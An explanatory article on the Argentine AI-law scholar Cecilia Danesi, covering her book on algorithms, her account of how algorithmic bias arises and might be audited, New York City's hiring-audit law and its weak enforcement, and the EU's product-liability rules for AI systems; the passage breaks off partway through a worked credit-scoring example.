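# Cecilia Danesi on algorithms, rights and AI law in Latin America

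## Who is Cecilia Danesi, and what does "El imperio de los algoritmos" argue?

Cecilia Celeste Danesi is an Argentine lawyer and researcher who writes, mostly in Spanish, about the law and ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). She is best known for *El imperio de los algoritmos* ("The Empire of Algorithms"), a book for general readers that the Argentine publisher Galerna published in 2022. It covers the automated systems that rank news, target advertising and monitor public places, and argues that people should keep control over decisions that affect their rights. Danesi teaches at the Pontifical University of Salamanca in Spain, where she co-directs a master's degree in the ethical governance of AI. Much of her academic work is about compensation for people harmed by AI systems, and she takes European Union law as a model for Latin America.

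### Career and current posts

Danesi came to AI through tort law, the part of private law that determines who must compensate whom for an injury. Her fullest CV is in *Derechos digitales y auditorías algorítmicas*, the 2026–27 guide to a course she teaches at the Pontifical University of Salamanca (UPSA). She has a law degree from the University of Buenos Aires (UBA) and a master's in tort law from the University of Girona, where she wrote her thesis on the damage that autonomous vehicles cause. She has also written a book on traffic accidents.

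Danesi has a joint doctorate in consumer law from the universities of Salamanca and Perugia. Her thesis, *Inteligencia Artificial y Derecho del Consumo*, examines whether the EU's 1985 directive on defective products still works when the product is an AI system. It cites web pages she consulted in January 2023, so she finished it after the popular book. The University of Salamanca is a public institution separate from UPSA, and profiles of her mention both.

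In 2024 Danesi was a researcher at the Institute for European Studies and Human Rights at UPSA, in Spain, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *Cecilia Danesi*, a profile attached to a policy brief on auditing algorithms that she co-wrote for Brazil's G20 presidency. By June 2026 she was professor and co-director of the master's, sharing the directorship with the faculty's vice-dean, Jesús Manuel Conderana Cerrillo. UPSA's *Gobernanza ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the leaflet for the degree, describes an online programme of 60 credits with 25 places. She is responsible for two of its courses this academic year. The one on digital rights and algorithmic audits runs until the end of January 2027. UPSA's *Violencia digital e IA generativa* describes the other, on digital violence and generative AI, which starts in February.

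Danesi's posts in Argentina are harder to date. Her UPSA CV lists teaching and research at UBA in civil obligations, tort law, and AI and law, and the post of deputy director of UBA's postgraduate course on AI and law, but gives no dates. She had a UBA research post in June 2023, when Huawei's *Talking AI and algorithms in Spain* (2023) introduced her as a researcher there and at the University of Salamanca. The programme for a UPSA conference, *Inteligencia artificial. Esperanzas e incertidumbres* (18 April, year unknown), lists her as both deputy director at UBA and co-director at Salamanca, so the two jobs overlapped at some point. It is uncertain whether she still holds the UBA deputy directorship as of December 2026.

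She also belongs to Women4EthicalAI, a UNESCO network of women experts who work on gender equality in AI. The 2026 leaflet lists this membership, a seat on an expert group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (the world body of national parliaments), and consultancy for the European Commission and for ParlAmericas, which links the legislatures of the Americas. The university wrote these entries itself to attract students. Dafna Feinholz, who co-chairs Women4EthicalAI, spoke at the opening of the master's summer school in 2026, which gives the UNESCO connection some outside support.

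### The edited collection and public work

Before the popular book, Danesi started a collection for lawyers, *Inteligencia artificial, tecnologías emergentes y derecho* ("Artificial intelligence, emerging technologies and law"), which she directs for the Argentine legal publisher Hammurabi. The first volume dates from 2020. The third, which she edited in 2022 and which seems to be the latest, has 272 pages and opens with an interview with Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI.

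The volumes mix doctrine with interviews, case notes and summaries of student research from UBA. The first covers facial recognition in criminal trials, transhumanism, implanted devices and an Argentine court ruling on the right to be forgotten. Danesi's long chapter in that volume discusses gender bias, data use, liability, consumers, health, the courts and social networks, and it looks like a first sketch of *El imperio de los algoritmos*. In the second volume, she and a co-author explain the European Commission's draft AI law, and other contributors discuss smart contracts, children's rights and the use of GPT-3, an early large language model, in legal practice. Most of these subjects have little in common beyond the technology, but breadth was probably more useful than a narrower focus because the field hardly existed in Argentine legal publishing.

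Danesi has also spoken to wider audiences. She gave a TEDx talk in the Patagonian city of Comodoro Rivadavia in 2020, and in June 2023 she discussed algorithms with the Polish researcher Aleksandra Przegalinska at a Huawei programme for young women. At the 2026 summer school, which she co-directed in Salamanca from 29 June to 3 July, she ran a workshop on managing projects with AI. The timetable in UPSA's *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) lists speakers from Google, Telefónica and Huawei alongside Iban García del Blanco, a former member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's AI law. Danesi criticises the power of large technology companies, and she clearly prefers to include them in the discussion. Her writing for policy readers includes a chapter on the United Nations and the region in *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial*, a volume from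 the intergovernmental Latin American and Caribbean Economic System (SELA).

### Algorithms, explanations and the EU's risk levels

An algorithm is a finite list of steps that turns an input into an output. For example, a bank might take a loan applicant's income, subtract existing debts, and lend if the remainder exceeds a set sum. Anyone who knows these steps can check the result by hand.

With machine learning, engineers instead collect thousands of past loans, each with a record of whether the borrower repaid, and choose a model with adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes those numbers little by little until the model's predictions fit the past cases well. The bank then applies the model to new applicants. No person wrote the resulting rule, and in deep learning, which stacks many layers of simple calculations, the rule may consist of millions or billions of numbers.

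In her thesis, Danesi strongly emphasizes autonomy and self-learning. She describes an AI system as making decisions almost or entirely independently of its designer and continuing to learn afterwards. This description fits some systems better than others, because many commercial models stop learning once released and change only when their makers update them.

Explainability is how well someone can explain why a system reached a given result. A loan officer can read a short decision tree to a rejected applicant, but with a deep network the bank may only be able to estimate which factors mattered most. The thesis's table of contents separates cases where explanation is technically impossible from those where it is legally impossible. The legal kind presumably covers trade secrets, where the law lets a company withhold an explanation it could give. Legislators can remove that obstacle, but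 the technical one limits what any law can usefully require.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the statute Danesi returns to most. It was still a proposal when she wrote the thesis. She called it unprecedented there, because a regional bloc was trying to regulate AI as a whole instead of sector by sector. The Act sorts systems by the harm they could do:

| Risk level | Examples | What the Act requires | Start date in the 2024 text |
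|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; manipulation that causes serious harm | A ban | 2 February 2025 |
| High | Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking; safety parts of regulated products | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight | 2 August 2026 for listed uses; 2 August 2027 for regulated products |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they face a machine or artificial content | 2 August 2026 |
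| Minimal | Spam filters, most video games | No specific duties | None |

Large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall outside these risk levels and have been subject to separate rules since 2 August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until, at the latest, December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products, so anyone relying on the original dates should check them against the text in force.

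### The argument of the book

*El imperio de los algoritmos* is 278 pages long and is subtitled "inclusive and ethical AI at the service of humanity". According to *Datificación, gobernanza y poder algorítmico*, Sáenz Leandro's (2024) review in the Barcelona journal *Revista CIDOB d'Afers Internacionals*, the book starts with definitions for newcomers and builds up to an argument for new rights and laws.

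After an opening chapter on algorithms, machine learning and deep learning, Danesi divides AI into "visible" and "invisible" kinds. Her example of visible AI is autonomous weapons, which people recognise as AI and argue about. Invisible AI includes the automated decisions inside online platforms, where users see a ranked feed or an advertisement but not the system that chose it. The book's title reflects this idea, and in the 2023 conversation that Huawei published, she said that most people do not realise they live in "an empire of algorithms". More AI has become visible since she made this distinction, because hundreds of millions of people now knowingly talk to chatbots, but users still don't see the ranking systems.

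The same chapter introduces "paternalistic autonomy". Sáenz Leandro reports the phrase without defining it, but in context it seems to mean that a system chooses for people, supposedly for their own good, while they still feel the choice was theirs. A navigation app that picks the route is a harmless example, and a platform that decides which political news a user sees is a less harmless one. Danesi also discusses technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and society can only adapt. She only partly shares this view. In the thesis she calls the advance of AI unstoppable but insists that the law must respond, even if late.

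The book then discusses AI's environmental impact, mainly the energy and materials used to train models. Danesi proposes "green algorithms" and AI that is "green by design", which generally means that developers include energy use in their design goals from the start instead of trying to offset it later. Sáenz Leandro stresses that Danesi is not a technological pessimist. She contrasts the industry's optimism about innovation with the harm its systems cause, and she acknowledges the contradictions in an industry that promises sustainability while it expands.

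The fourth chapter covers bias and her "P.E.A. formula" for where it comes from. The book then turns to social networks and elections, including Facebook's electoral experiments of the 2010s, Twitter's political role, and Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users and used it for political campaigns. Danesi's point, as Sáenz Leandro presents it, is that private platforms shape public debate and so affect freedom of expression and protection from discrimination. It is unclear how many votes the firm's profiling changed, but her point holds even if the number is small. She concludes that some decisions should not be left to machines, especially where fundamental rights are at stake, and that algorithmic audits should become standard.

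The book dates from 2022 and could say little about generative AI, which is where it has aged most. Danesi has been filling this gap in her teaching. Her course on digital violence covers fake news videos, which threaten elections and the right to information, and pornographic deepfakes, which mostly harm women. The course description overstates the role of AI when it attributes absolutely all platform management to AI systems, since the course's own topics include content reviewers, the people platforms employ to check posts. This mix of human and automated review matters for law because a user who appeals against a deleted post needs to know whether a person ever looked at it.

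The sixth chapter covers surveillance, from facial recognition to social credit schemes that score citizens on their conduct, with particular attention to Latin America. According to Sáenz Leandro, Danesi finds that opaque systems, the power of the large technology companies and the absence of regulation worsen the region's privacy problems.

Danesi ends hopefully, arguing that societies can reduce bias through more diverse design teams, human control and specific laws. An appendix surveys AI regulation across Latin America, Spain and Portugal. Sáenz Leandro sums up her closing argument in his own formula, that human control plus a right to information equals a right to informed decisions. The formula suits consumer law, the field she comes from, where a borrower who learns that a model scored the application can ask for a human review or go to another bank. It fits her surveillance chapter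 much less well, because someone who walks past a police camera may read a sign announcing facial recognition and still have no decision to make. In such cases, protection depends almost entirely on human control, which then means limits on what the police may install.

### Reception

The book appears to have received little scholarly response. Sáenz Leandro, a doctoral researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, reviewed it favorably two years after publication. He praises its friendly style and its reach beyond law and computing, and he considers the chapter on bias, where Danesi insists on explainable algorithms, the high point. He also recommends the appendix to anyone who wants to compare legislation in the region.

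He names two subjects that Danesi leaves to others. One is what people do with these systems, especially in Latin America. He points to research by Emiliano Treré and Tiziano Bonini on "algorithmic resistance", and to work by Ignacio Siles and Edgar Gómez-Cruz on "mutual domestication", in which users and platform algorithms gradually adapt to each other. His summary of the chapters doesn't suggest that the book discusses this subject. Danesi seems to see her readers mainly as people to inform and protect. That is natural for a lawyer, but it has a drawback, because a right to an explanation will work differently for delivery riders who already trade theories about how their app assigns orders than for people who have never noticed an algorithm.

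The other gap concerns the state. Sáenz Leandro asks whether Latin American governments, in their hurry to modernise, help technology companies extend their power and surveillance at the expense of citizens' rights. He draws on scholars who study how Silicon Valley's outlook and the region's technological dependence shape the systems its governments adopt. Danesi partly addresses this question by giving examples of algorithms in Latin American public administration and criticising how surveillance technology operates in the region. But she seems not to examine governments as intermediaries that buy companies' systems, bring them into welfare offices and police stations, and lend them public authority.

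Her 2026–27 course on digital rights similarly presents the state mainly as a check on companies, through a unit on designing and running agencies that supervise AI. If Sáenz Leandro is right, such an agency would also need the power and independence to examine what its own government buys.

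## How do algorithms come to discriminate, and can audits prevent it?

Algorithmic bias is an automated system's systematic tendency to treat some groups worse than others. Danesi and Mario Torres Jarrín, a specialist in technology diplomacy, call it the "main danger" of AI in their 2024 policy brief, *Auditing algorithms as a way to prevent algorithmic bias*. They wrote the brief for T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised Brazil's G20 presidency. They argue that people's prejudices pass into AI systems, which then widen and entrench social gaps.

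The International AI Safety Report, written by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and ranks none of them first. Its 2025 edition listed bias as a malfunction, along with unreliability and loss of human control. Danesi and Torres Jarrín assert their ranking without comparing bias with any of these other risks. Their case for audits doesn't depend on the ranking, because bias would be worth checking for even if other risks were greater.

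### The P.E.A. formula

In *El imperio de los algoritmos*, Danesi traces bias to three sources, which she combines in the "P.E.A. formula": the programmer (*programador*), the training (*entrenamiento*) and the system's later learning (*aprendizaje*). Sáenz Leandro lists them in his review without explaining how each works, but a hiring system can illustrate them. Suppose a retail chain wants software that ranks applicants for store manager.

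The programmers first have to define a good manager in terms a computer can measure. If they choose "stayed five years without a long absence", they put many women who took maternity leave at a disadvantage before the system processes any CVs, even if nobody on the team dislikes women.

The programmers then train the model on the chain's past applications and their outcomes. If the chain mostly promoted men, the model learns to associate whatever is common on men's CVs with success, because the data don't separate the chain's old preferences from the applicants' ability. Deleting the field for sex helps less than one might expect, because schools, sports and employment gaps still carry much of the same information.

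The third source appears once recruiters use the system. Say it shows them 20 equally good CVs, 14 from men and 6 from women, and they call half of each group. The log then contains seven successful men and three successful women. The recruiters treated the CVs they saw equally, but a new version trained on this log would learn from data skewed by the previous ranking. In *Reescribir las reglas colectivas en la era de la ‘algocracia’*, an essay for the magazine *Telos*, Danesi (2025) makes a similar point about ordinary users, who teach a system their stereotypes along with their tastes each time they interact with it. For models that stop learning once released, the third source matters only when the maker retrains them on records of use.

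The formula has no obvious place for the employer who buys the finished tool. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits* that employers using automated hiring tools set different score thresholds for letting candidates through. A model that scores men slightly higher may do little harm at a company that interviews the top half of applicants and much more at one that interviews the top 5%, even if the programmer, the training data and the later learning are the same.

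### Four cases

In the T20 Brasil brief, Danesi and Torres Jarrín give five examples of bias, with almost no figures. One is the general case of social media filters that reinforce stereotypes, and the other four are specific systems. The original reports show that these four differ greatly in what went wrong and how people found out.

Amazon's recruiting tool closely fits the second part of the formula. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had built an experimental system to rate applicants from one to five stars, trained on CVs it had received over ten years, most of them from men. The system marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the system neutral to those terms but could not be sure that it would not use other proxies for sex, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. According to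 Reuters, recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone, so it is unclear how many women were rejected because of the tool.

The Google Photos case came from a user's discovery rather than a study. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised, and in 2018 *Wired* found that it had dealt with the problem largely by blocking the label.

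IDEMIA is a French company that sells face recognition to police and border agencies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested its algorithms by comparing photographs of different people and counting how often the software declared them the same person. *Wired* reported in 2019 that, at one setting, the software falsely matched white women about once in 10,000 comparisons and Black women about once in 1,000. The company said it had not released the tested versions commercially.

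In the fourth case, from 2023, Bloomberg journalists used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce about 5,100 pictures, 300 for each of 14 occupations and three categories related to crime. They sorted the people shown by apparent gender and skin tone. Women made up about 3% of the judges in the pictures, compared with 34% of judges in the United States. About 70% of the fast-food workers in the pictures had darker skin, although about 70% of American fast-food workers are white. This comparison supports Danesi and Torres Jarrín's claim that the generated world is worse than the physical one, because the model exaggerated inequality in the labour market instead of just copying it.

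An auditor would need a different test for each of these four systems. The test would measure the shares of women and men who get through for Amazon, and the rate of false matches for IDEMIA. For Stable Diffusion, it would compare the images with the real workforce, though the auditor would also have to decide whether the real workforce is the right target. Almost any average would have hidden the Google Photos error, which one offended user found.

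### Gender bias

In an interview for Silicon Republic's *Abstract, ubiquitous and opaque* (2023), Danesi said that algorithmic bias had struck her more than anything else in her early research, which led her to specialise in AI, gender equality and human rights. Her examples of bias in the *Telos* essay include search engines that perpetuate sexist stereotypes and hiring algorithms that penalise women because the historical data favour men. She also criticises the ideals of beauty that social networks present to young people. She wants programmers to receive compulsory training in human rights, gender equality and diversity, and she wants people of different genders, cultures and social backgrounds to help design and supervise systems.

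Recent studies offer mixed evidence for the claim about hiring. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five widely used models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs, with names randomly assigned to signal sex and race. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off, these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. The results of Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, are closer to what Danesi describes. When ChatGPT wrote CVs, it portrayed women as younger and less experienced, and when it rated CVs, it gave older men higher ratings.

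Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and neither examined a real employer's decisions. Still, the results suggest that the direction of gender bias depends on the model, the applicant's age and the task, so nobody can safely infer it from the history of the labour market. Danesi's usual example is therefore less general than she presents it, but the results strengthen her argument for testing each system.

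### From disclosure to compulsory audits

Under the proposal in the T20 Brasil brief, companies would first have to disclose that they use AI and explain how it works, including its objectives and variables. Auditors could then examine the high-risk systems for discrimination and unrepresentative data. Danesi and Torres Jarrín insist on legal requirements because they think ethical principles without legal force end up as "a dead letter".

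Audits are only part of what they ask G20 governments to do. Their seven recommendations are an interdisciplinary expert committee, a strategic plan for AI, mandatory supervision of high-risk algorithms, studies of disruptive technologies leading to an international treaty, permanent talks between the G20 and the large technology companies, joint research by the T20 think tanks, and education reform at all levels. None of the seven describes how an audit should work.

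Danesi told Silicon Republic that people don't need the mathematical formula, and that disclosing it might conflict with intellectual property, but that they do need the variables and their weights. If race is a variable in awarding a scholarship, anyone can tell that the system discriminates. This kind of disclosure works for a simple scoring system, but it probably wouldn't have revealed the problem at Amazon, which came from words that correlated with being a woman. It also works badly for a deep network, whose millions of weights have no individual meaning. An auditor can instead compare results, such as how many men and women a tool selects. This requires only a record of who applied and who was selected, not an explanation of the model. So the first and simplest thing for a company to disclose is that it uses such a tool.

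European law takes a different approach, and Danesi and Torres Jarrín cite two parts of it with approval. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to examine its data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, the third source in the P.E.A. formula.

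The other duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Before first using a high-risk system, an organisation has to describe how it will use the system, whom the system may affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee it and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. It must then notify the supervising authority of the result. But this duty mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys software to sort CVs doesn't have to do the assessment, although the Act classes that software as high-risk.

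The Act also does not generally require an outside audit of hiring software. The maker checks its own compliance before putting the product on the market. In *Auditoria i control dels sistemes d'intel·ligència artificial d'alt risc al sector públic*, Cañabate Pérez treats this conformity assessment as one of several controls on the systems that public administrations use, along with quality management and monitoring after release. Together, these controls cover more of a system's life than a yearly audit does. However, they fall well short of the independent examination Danesi wants, because they leave most of the checking to the company with the most to lose from a bad result.

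UNESCO's version is broader and weaker. The *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, includes an ethical impact assessment under which governments should have the benefits and risks of AI systems identified in advance, with particular attention to human rights and vulnerable groups, and should keep monitoring them afterwards. States apply the recommendation voluntarily, so by Danesi and Torres Jarrín's own standard it has no practical effect until a legislature acts on it. They seem to accept this, since they offer it as a guideline for the binding rules they want.

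### New York City's hiring-audit law

Danesi and Torres Jarrín cite New York City's Local Law 144 as an example of a law that already requires independent bias audits. In force since July 2023, it covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. Testifying as head of the city agency that enforces the law, Mayuga (2025) said in *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce* that it bans the use of such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

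The main number in an audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 24 of the women. Dividing the lower selection rate, 0.24, by the higher, 0.40, gives an impact ratio of 0.6, meaning that the tool selects women at 60% of the rate for men. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

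US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example clearly fails it. The employer could still keep using the tool under Local Law 144, because the law sets no minimum ratio and only requires employers to publish the numbers. Danesi and Torres Jarrín describe the audits as a way to detect and prevent bias, but under this law prevention depends on employers' embarrassment, applicants choosing to go elsewhere, and other discrimination laws.

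Very few employers have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law, because a tool falls under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software 40% of the weight and an interview 60% isn't covered, but would be if the weights were reversed. Employers make this judgement themselves, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

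The notices don't help applicants much either. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer usually doesn't have to provide one.

The audits that do exist are hard to rely on. Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and collected 116 audits, contained in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This and the earlier study's finding that 96% of individual ratios were above that line can both be true, because a report in that study contained about 30 ratios on average, and an audit needs only one low ratio to be counted in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men and women alone. An auditor who looked only for the gender bias Danesi most often describes would therefore have found nothing below the threshold, and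 could also have missed bias against women of particular racial groups, as in the IDEMIA case.

Missing data are a worse problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. If the example above also included 20 women who had not stated their sex, rejecting all 20 would lower the women's rate to 24 out of 120 and the impact ratio to 0.5. Selecting all 20 would raise the rate to 44 out of 120 and the ratio to about 0.92, above the 0.8 threshold. Gerchick and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case. They admit that this case is unlikely, and the figure was 28% if the unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

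Some audits had no clear connection to hiring. The law allows "test data" where real records are insufficient, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so a reader often can't tell whether the published ratios include any of the employer's own applicants. One auditor marked tools "passed" even where demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it gave a failing result.

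Enforcement was just as weak. The New York State Comptroller examined the city agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency waited for complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. It found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same documents. The agency hadn't consulted the city's technology office. In mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

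The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a research division. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the city's AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. In a November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. These changes could strengthen enforcement, but most of Levine's early initiatives concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, and even with more inspectors, employers will still be free to decide that a tool is out of scope.

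New York therefore provides little evidence on whether audits can reduce discrimination. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether hiring has become fairer or less fair under the law. The city has tested only audits with no pass mark and almost no inspection, carried out by employers who acknowledge that they need one.

### Who audits, by what measure, and with what penalty?

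The New York law failed on these three points, and the T20 Brasil brief resolves none of them. Danesi's later *Telos* essay partly answers the first. It says that independent, interdisciplinary teams should examine high-risk systems much as outside auditors examine a company's accounts. The teams should look at social and legal effects as well as technical ones, especially in justice, health, security and public administration.

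The comparison with accounting is useful but doesn't settle much. New York also requires independent auditors, and the employer chooses and pays them, as companies do with their accountants. Financial auditors, however, work to common standards and can see the books. Employers in New York mostly lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that these employers and their auditors usually can't access the vendor's training data or the tools' internal workings. Without that access, an interdisciplinary team could count results but say little about which part of the P.E.A. formula had caused them.

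Danesi gives no measure in the essay, and choosing one is getting harder as employers move from scoring tools to AI agents that carry out several steps. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by such agents, includes a check on whether an agent demands extra evidence more often for candidates from some groups than from others. Two groups could have the same selection rate even though members of one had to supply extra evidence much more often, and New York's audits would not detect this. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that prominent audits concentrate on consequential decisions such as hiring and child protection, and it samples everyday activities instead. Danesi's limit to high-risk systems is sensible if auditors are scarce, but it might well exclude some of her own examples, such as the photo app and the image generator.

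She proposes no penalty either. New York's is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. As Wright and colleagues observe, a discrimination lawsuit can cost an employer much more than that, and a published audit with a ratio of 0.6 would help someone bring one. An employer that expects a bad result may find it cheaper to risk the fine than to publish, so a compulsory audit needs either a penalty larger than the cost of publishing a bad result or some legal protection for companies that report a problem and fix it.

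## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm?

Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm. Usually the victim must show that the defendant was at fault, for example that a driver was looking at a phone. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for harm they caused even if they were careful. Legislators tend to reserve strict liability for dangerous activities and for manufacturers, who can insure against injuries and spread the cost over everything they sell.

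Fault is often hard to find when an AI system causes harm. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, the people who wrote its software, trained its model, assembled it and sent it out may all have worked carefully. Since 1985, the EU has had a form of strict liability that might cover such cases. Under Directive 85/374, a producer pays for the damage its defective product causes, and the victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. In her doctoral thesis, Danesi examines the directive concept by concept and then assesses the European Commission's September 2022 proposal to reform it.

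That reform became Directive 2024/2853, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, as Rödl & Partner's *The New Product Liability Directive and Innovations in AI* explains. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 rules still apply to older products. Victims can sue for up to ten years after a product goes on sale, so courts will use both texts well into the 2030s.

The public copy of the thesis reduces many sections of chapters 3 and 4, and her final list of what the reform should contain, to little more than a heading and the words "No apto publicación" ("not suitable for publication"). Her conclusions summarise most of her answers, but often without the arguments for them.

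### Software and its producers

The 1985 directive defines a product as any movable thing, plus electricity. A robot clearly fits, but a downloaded program may not. Danesi concludes that courts should read the definition broadly enough to include AI systems. She notes that Spanish law already treats floppy disks containing programs as movables, though only after some debate. That precedent offers limited help when the program runs on a remote server and the customer never receives a disk.

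The new directive explicitly lists software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. Danesi approves of the wider definition, but she quotes the Spanish jurist Carlos Gómez Ligüerre, who doubts the reason given for the exemption, that liability hinders innovation. He argues that if so, it presumably hinders innovation in paid software too. A free app that collects personal data can also count as commercial and lose the exemption, unless it needs the data only for purposes such as security.

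Under the old rules, the producer is whoever makes the finished product, a raw material or a component, or sells the product under their own brand. With AI, one company may design the algorithm while another builds the device and adds the sensors. Danesi wants the definition to include designers and providers of connected services, as it largely does in the new directive. A company that supplies live traffic data to a self-driving car, for example, can be liable as the maker of a component if the carmaker controls or authorises the service. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or, as a last resort, the firm that stores and ships the product.

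Danesi thinks this last group includes cloud storage companies such as Amazon and Google. She is probably mistaken. The Spanish word *almacenamiento* can mean storing goods or data, but the English text uses "warehousing" and lists it with packaging, addressing and dispatching.

### Bias as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Danesi explains that courts look at the expectations of the public in general, not those of the particular victim. Her Spanish examples include bottles that exploded because of a manufacturing fault, and a cot designed with its bars too far apart, so that a baby became trapped and suffocated. A biased AI system is more like the cot, because every copy has the same flaw.

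She concludes that the concept of defect must adapt to AI and cover features such as algorithmic bias, security failures and learning after sale. The public copy includes only the headings of her argument about bias. They show that she went through the sources of bias in her P.E.A. formula, then discussed bias as a defect and the damage it causes.

Her conclusion is easiest to defend when bias causes physical injury, because an unfair credit score is much harder to describe as unsafe. Suppose a program for detecting skin cancer was trained mainly on pictures of light skin and misses tumours on dark skin. Patients are entitled to expect a medical product to work on them, and the developer could have used more varied pictures. A patient whose cancer goes untreated has been physically injured, so even the 1985 directive could apply if the court accepts that the program is a product.

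The new directive also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Danesi welcomes this, but she sees a difficulty with products that learn from the public. Microsoft blamed malicious users when its chatbot Tay began posting offensive messages soon after its release in 2016. The law already expects manufacturers to allow for some misuse, but Danesi doubts that legislation can specify in advance how much, because a level of security that is normal today may seem careless in a few years.

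### Updates and unknown risks

Under the 1985 directive, a producer isn't liable for a defect that probably arose after it put the product into circulation. This makes sense for a kettle, but the maker of an AI system may change it every month. Danesi therefore argues that a producer who controls updates should remain liable for defects in them. The new directive adopts this rule, and a manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update that the product needs to remain safe. Owners who ignore an update they were offered may have to bear the loss themselves.

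Updates also affect the development-risk defence, which protects a producer who proves that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. From the start, supporters have said it encourages companies to bring out new products, and opponents have said it leaves injured consumers to pay for progress. The 1985 directive let each country decide whether to keep it, and Spain excludes it for medicines and food.

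Danesi would keep the defence but limit it. If a carmaker sells a self-driving car in 2027 and researchers discover a new way to hack its brakes in 2029, the company could argue under the old rule that nobody knew of the danger in 2027. Danesi argues that a company responsible for updates must use new discoveries to keep the car working as promised, though it doesn't have to offer upgrades that merely add features. The new directive has much the same effect, because the defence depends on what science could reveal for as long as the manufacturer controls the product.

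Danesi's distinction between updates and upgrades is less clear than it looks. Her example of a necessary update is a technical advance that could prevent a road accident. But almost any improvement to a self-driving car's software might prevent some accident, so by that standard the manufacturer would have to install nearly all of them.

### Proving a defect in an opaque system

For most victims, the main obstacle is evidence. Technical limits and trade secrets can block an explanation, and the system's owner may have no duty to give one. Danesi also cites the Italian jurist Andrea Bertolini, who finds that claims over technologically advanced products rarely reach court, partly because the loss is small compared with the cost of a complex lawsuit.

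Danesi considers it urgent to lighten the victim's burden, and the new directive does this. If the victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court can also presume the defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

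Two of Danesi's comments on the 2022 draft match changes in the final text. She argued that courts should use the second presumption only after trying to obtain the evidence, and it now applies where the difficulty remains "despite the disclosure of evidence". She also found it paradoxical that victims had to prove that the product contributed to the damage to benefit from a presumption about causation. The legislators removed that condition.

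She also proposed, unsuccessfully, that judges be able to require help from third parties who might hold useful information. This matters for AI because the company a victim sues may have bought its model or data from someone else. Victims will still need to pay experts, so the new rules may do little for people with small losses.

### A woman whom the bank refuses a loan

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system that gives women lower scores than men with the same income and repayment record. The bank refuses a woman a car loan, so she borrows from another lender at a higher rate and pays an extra €1,500.

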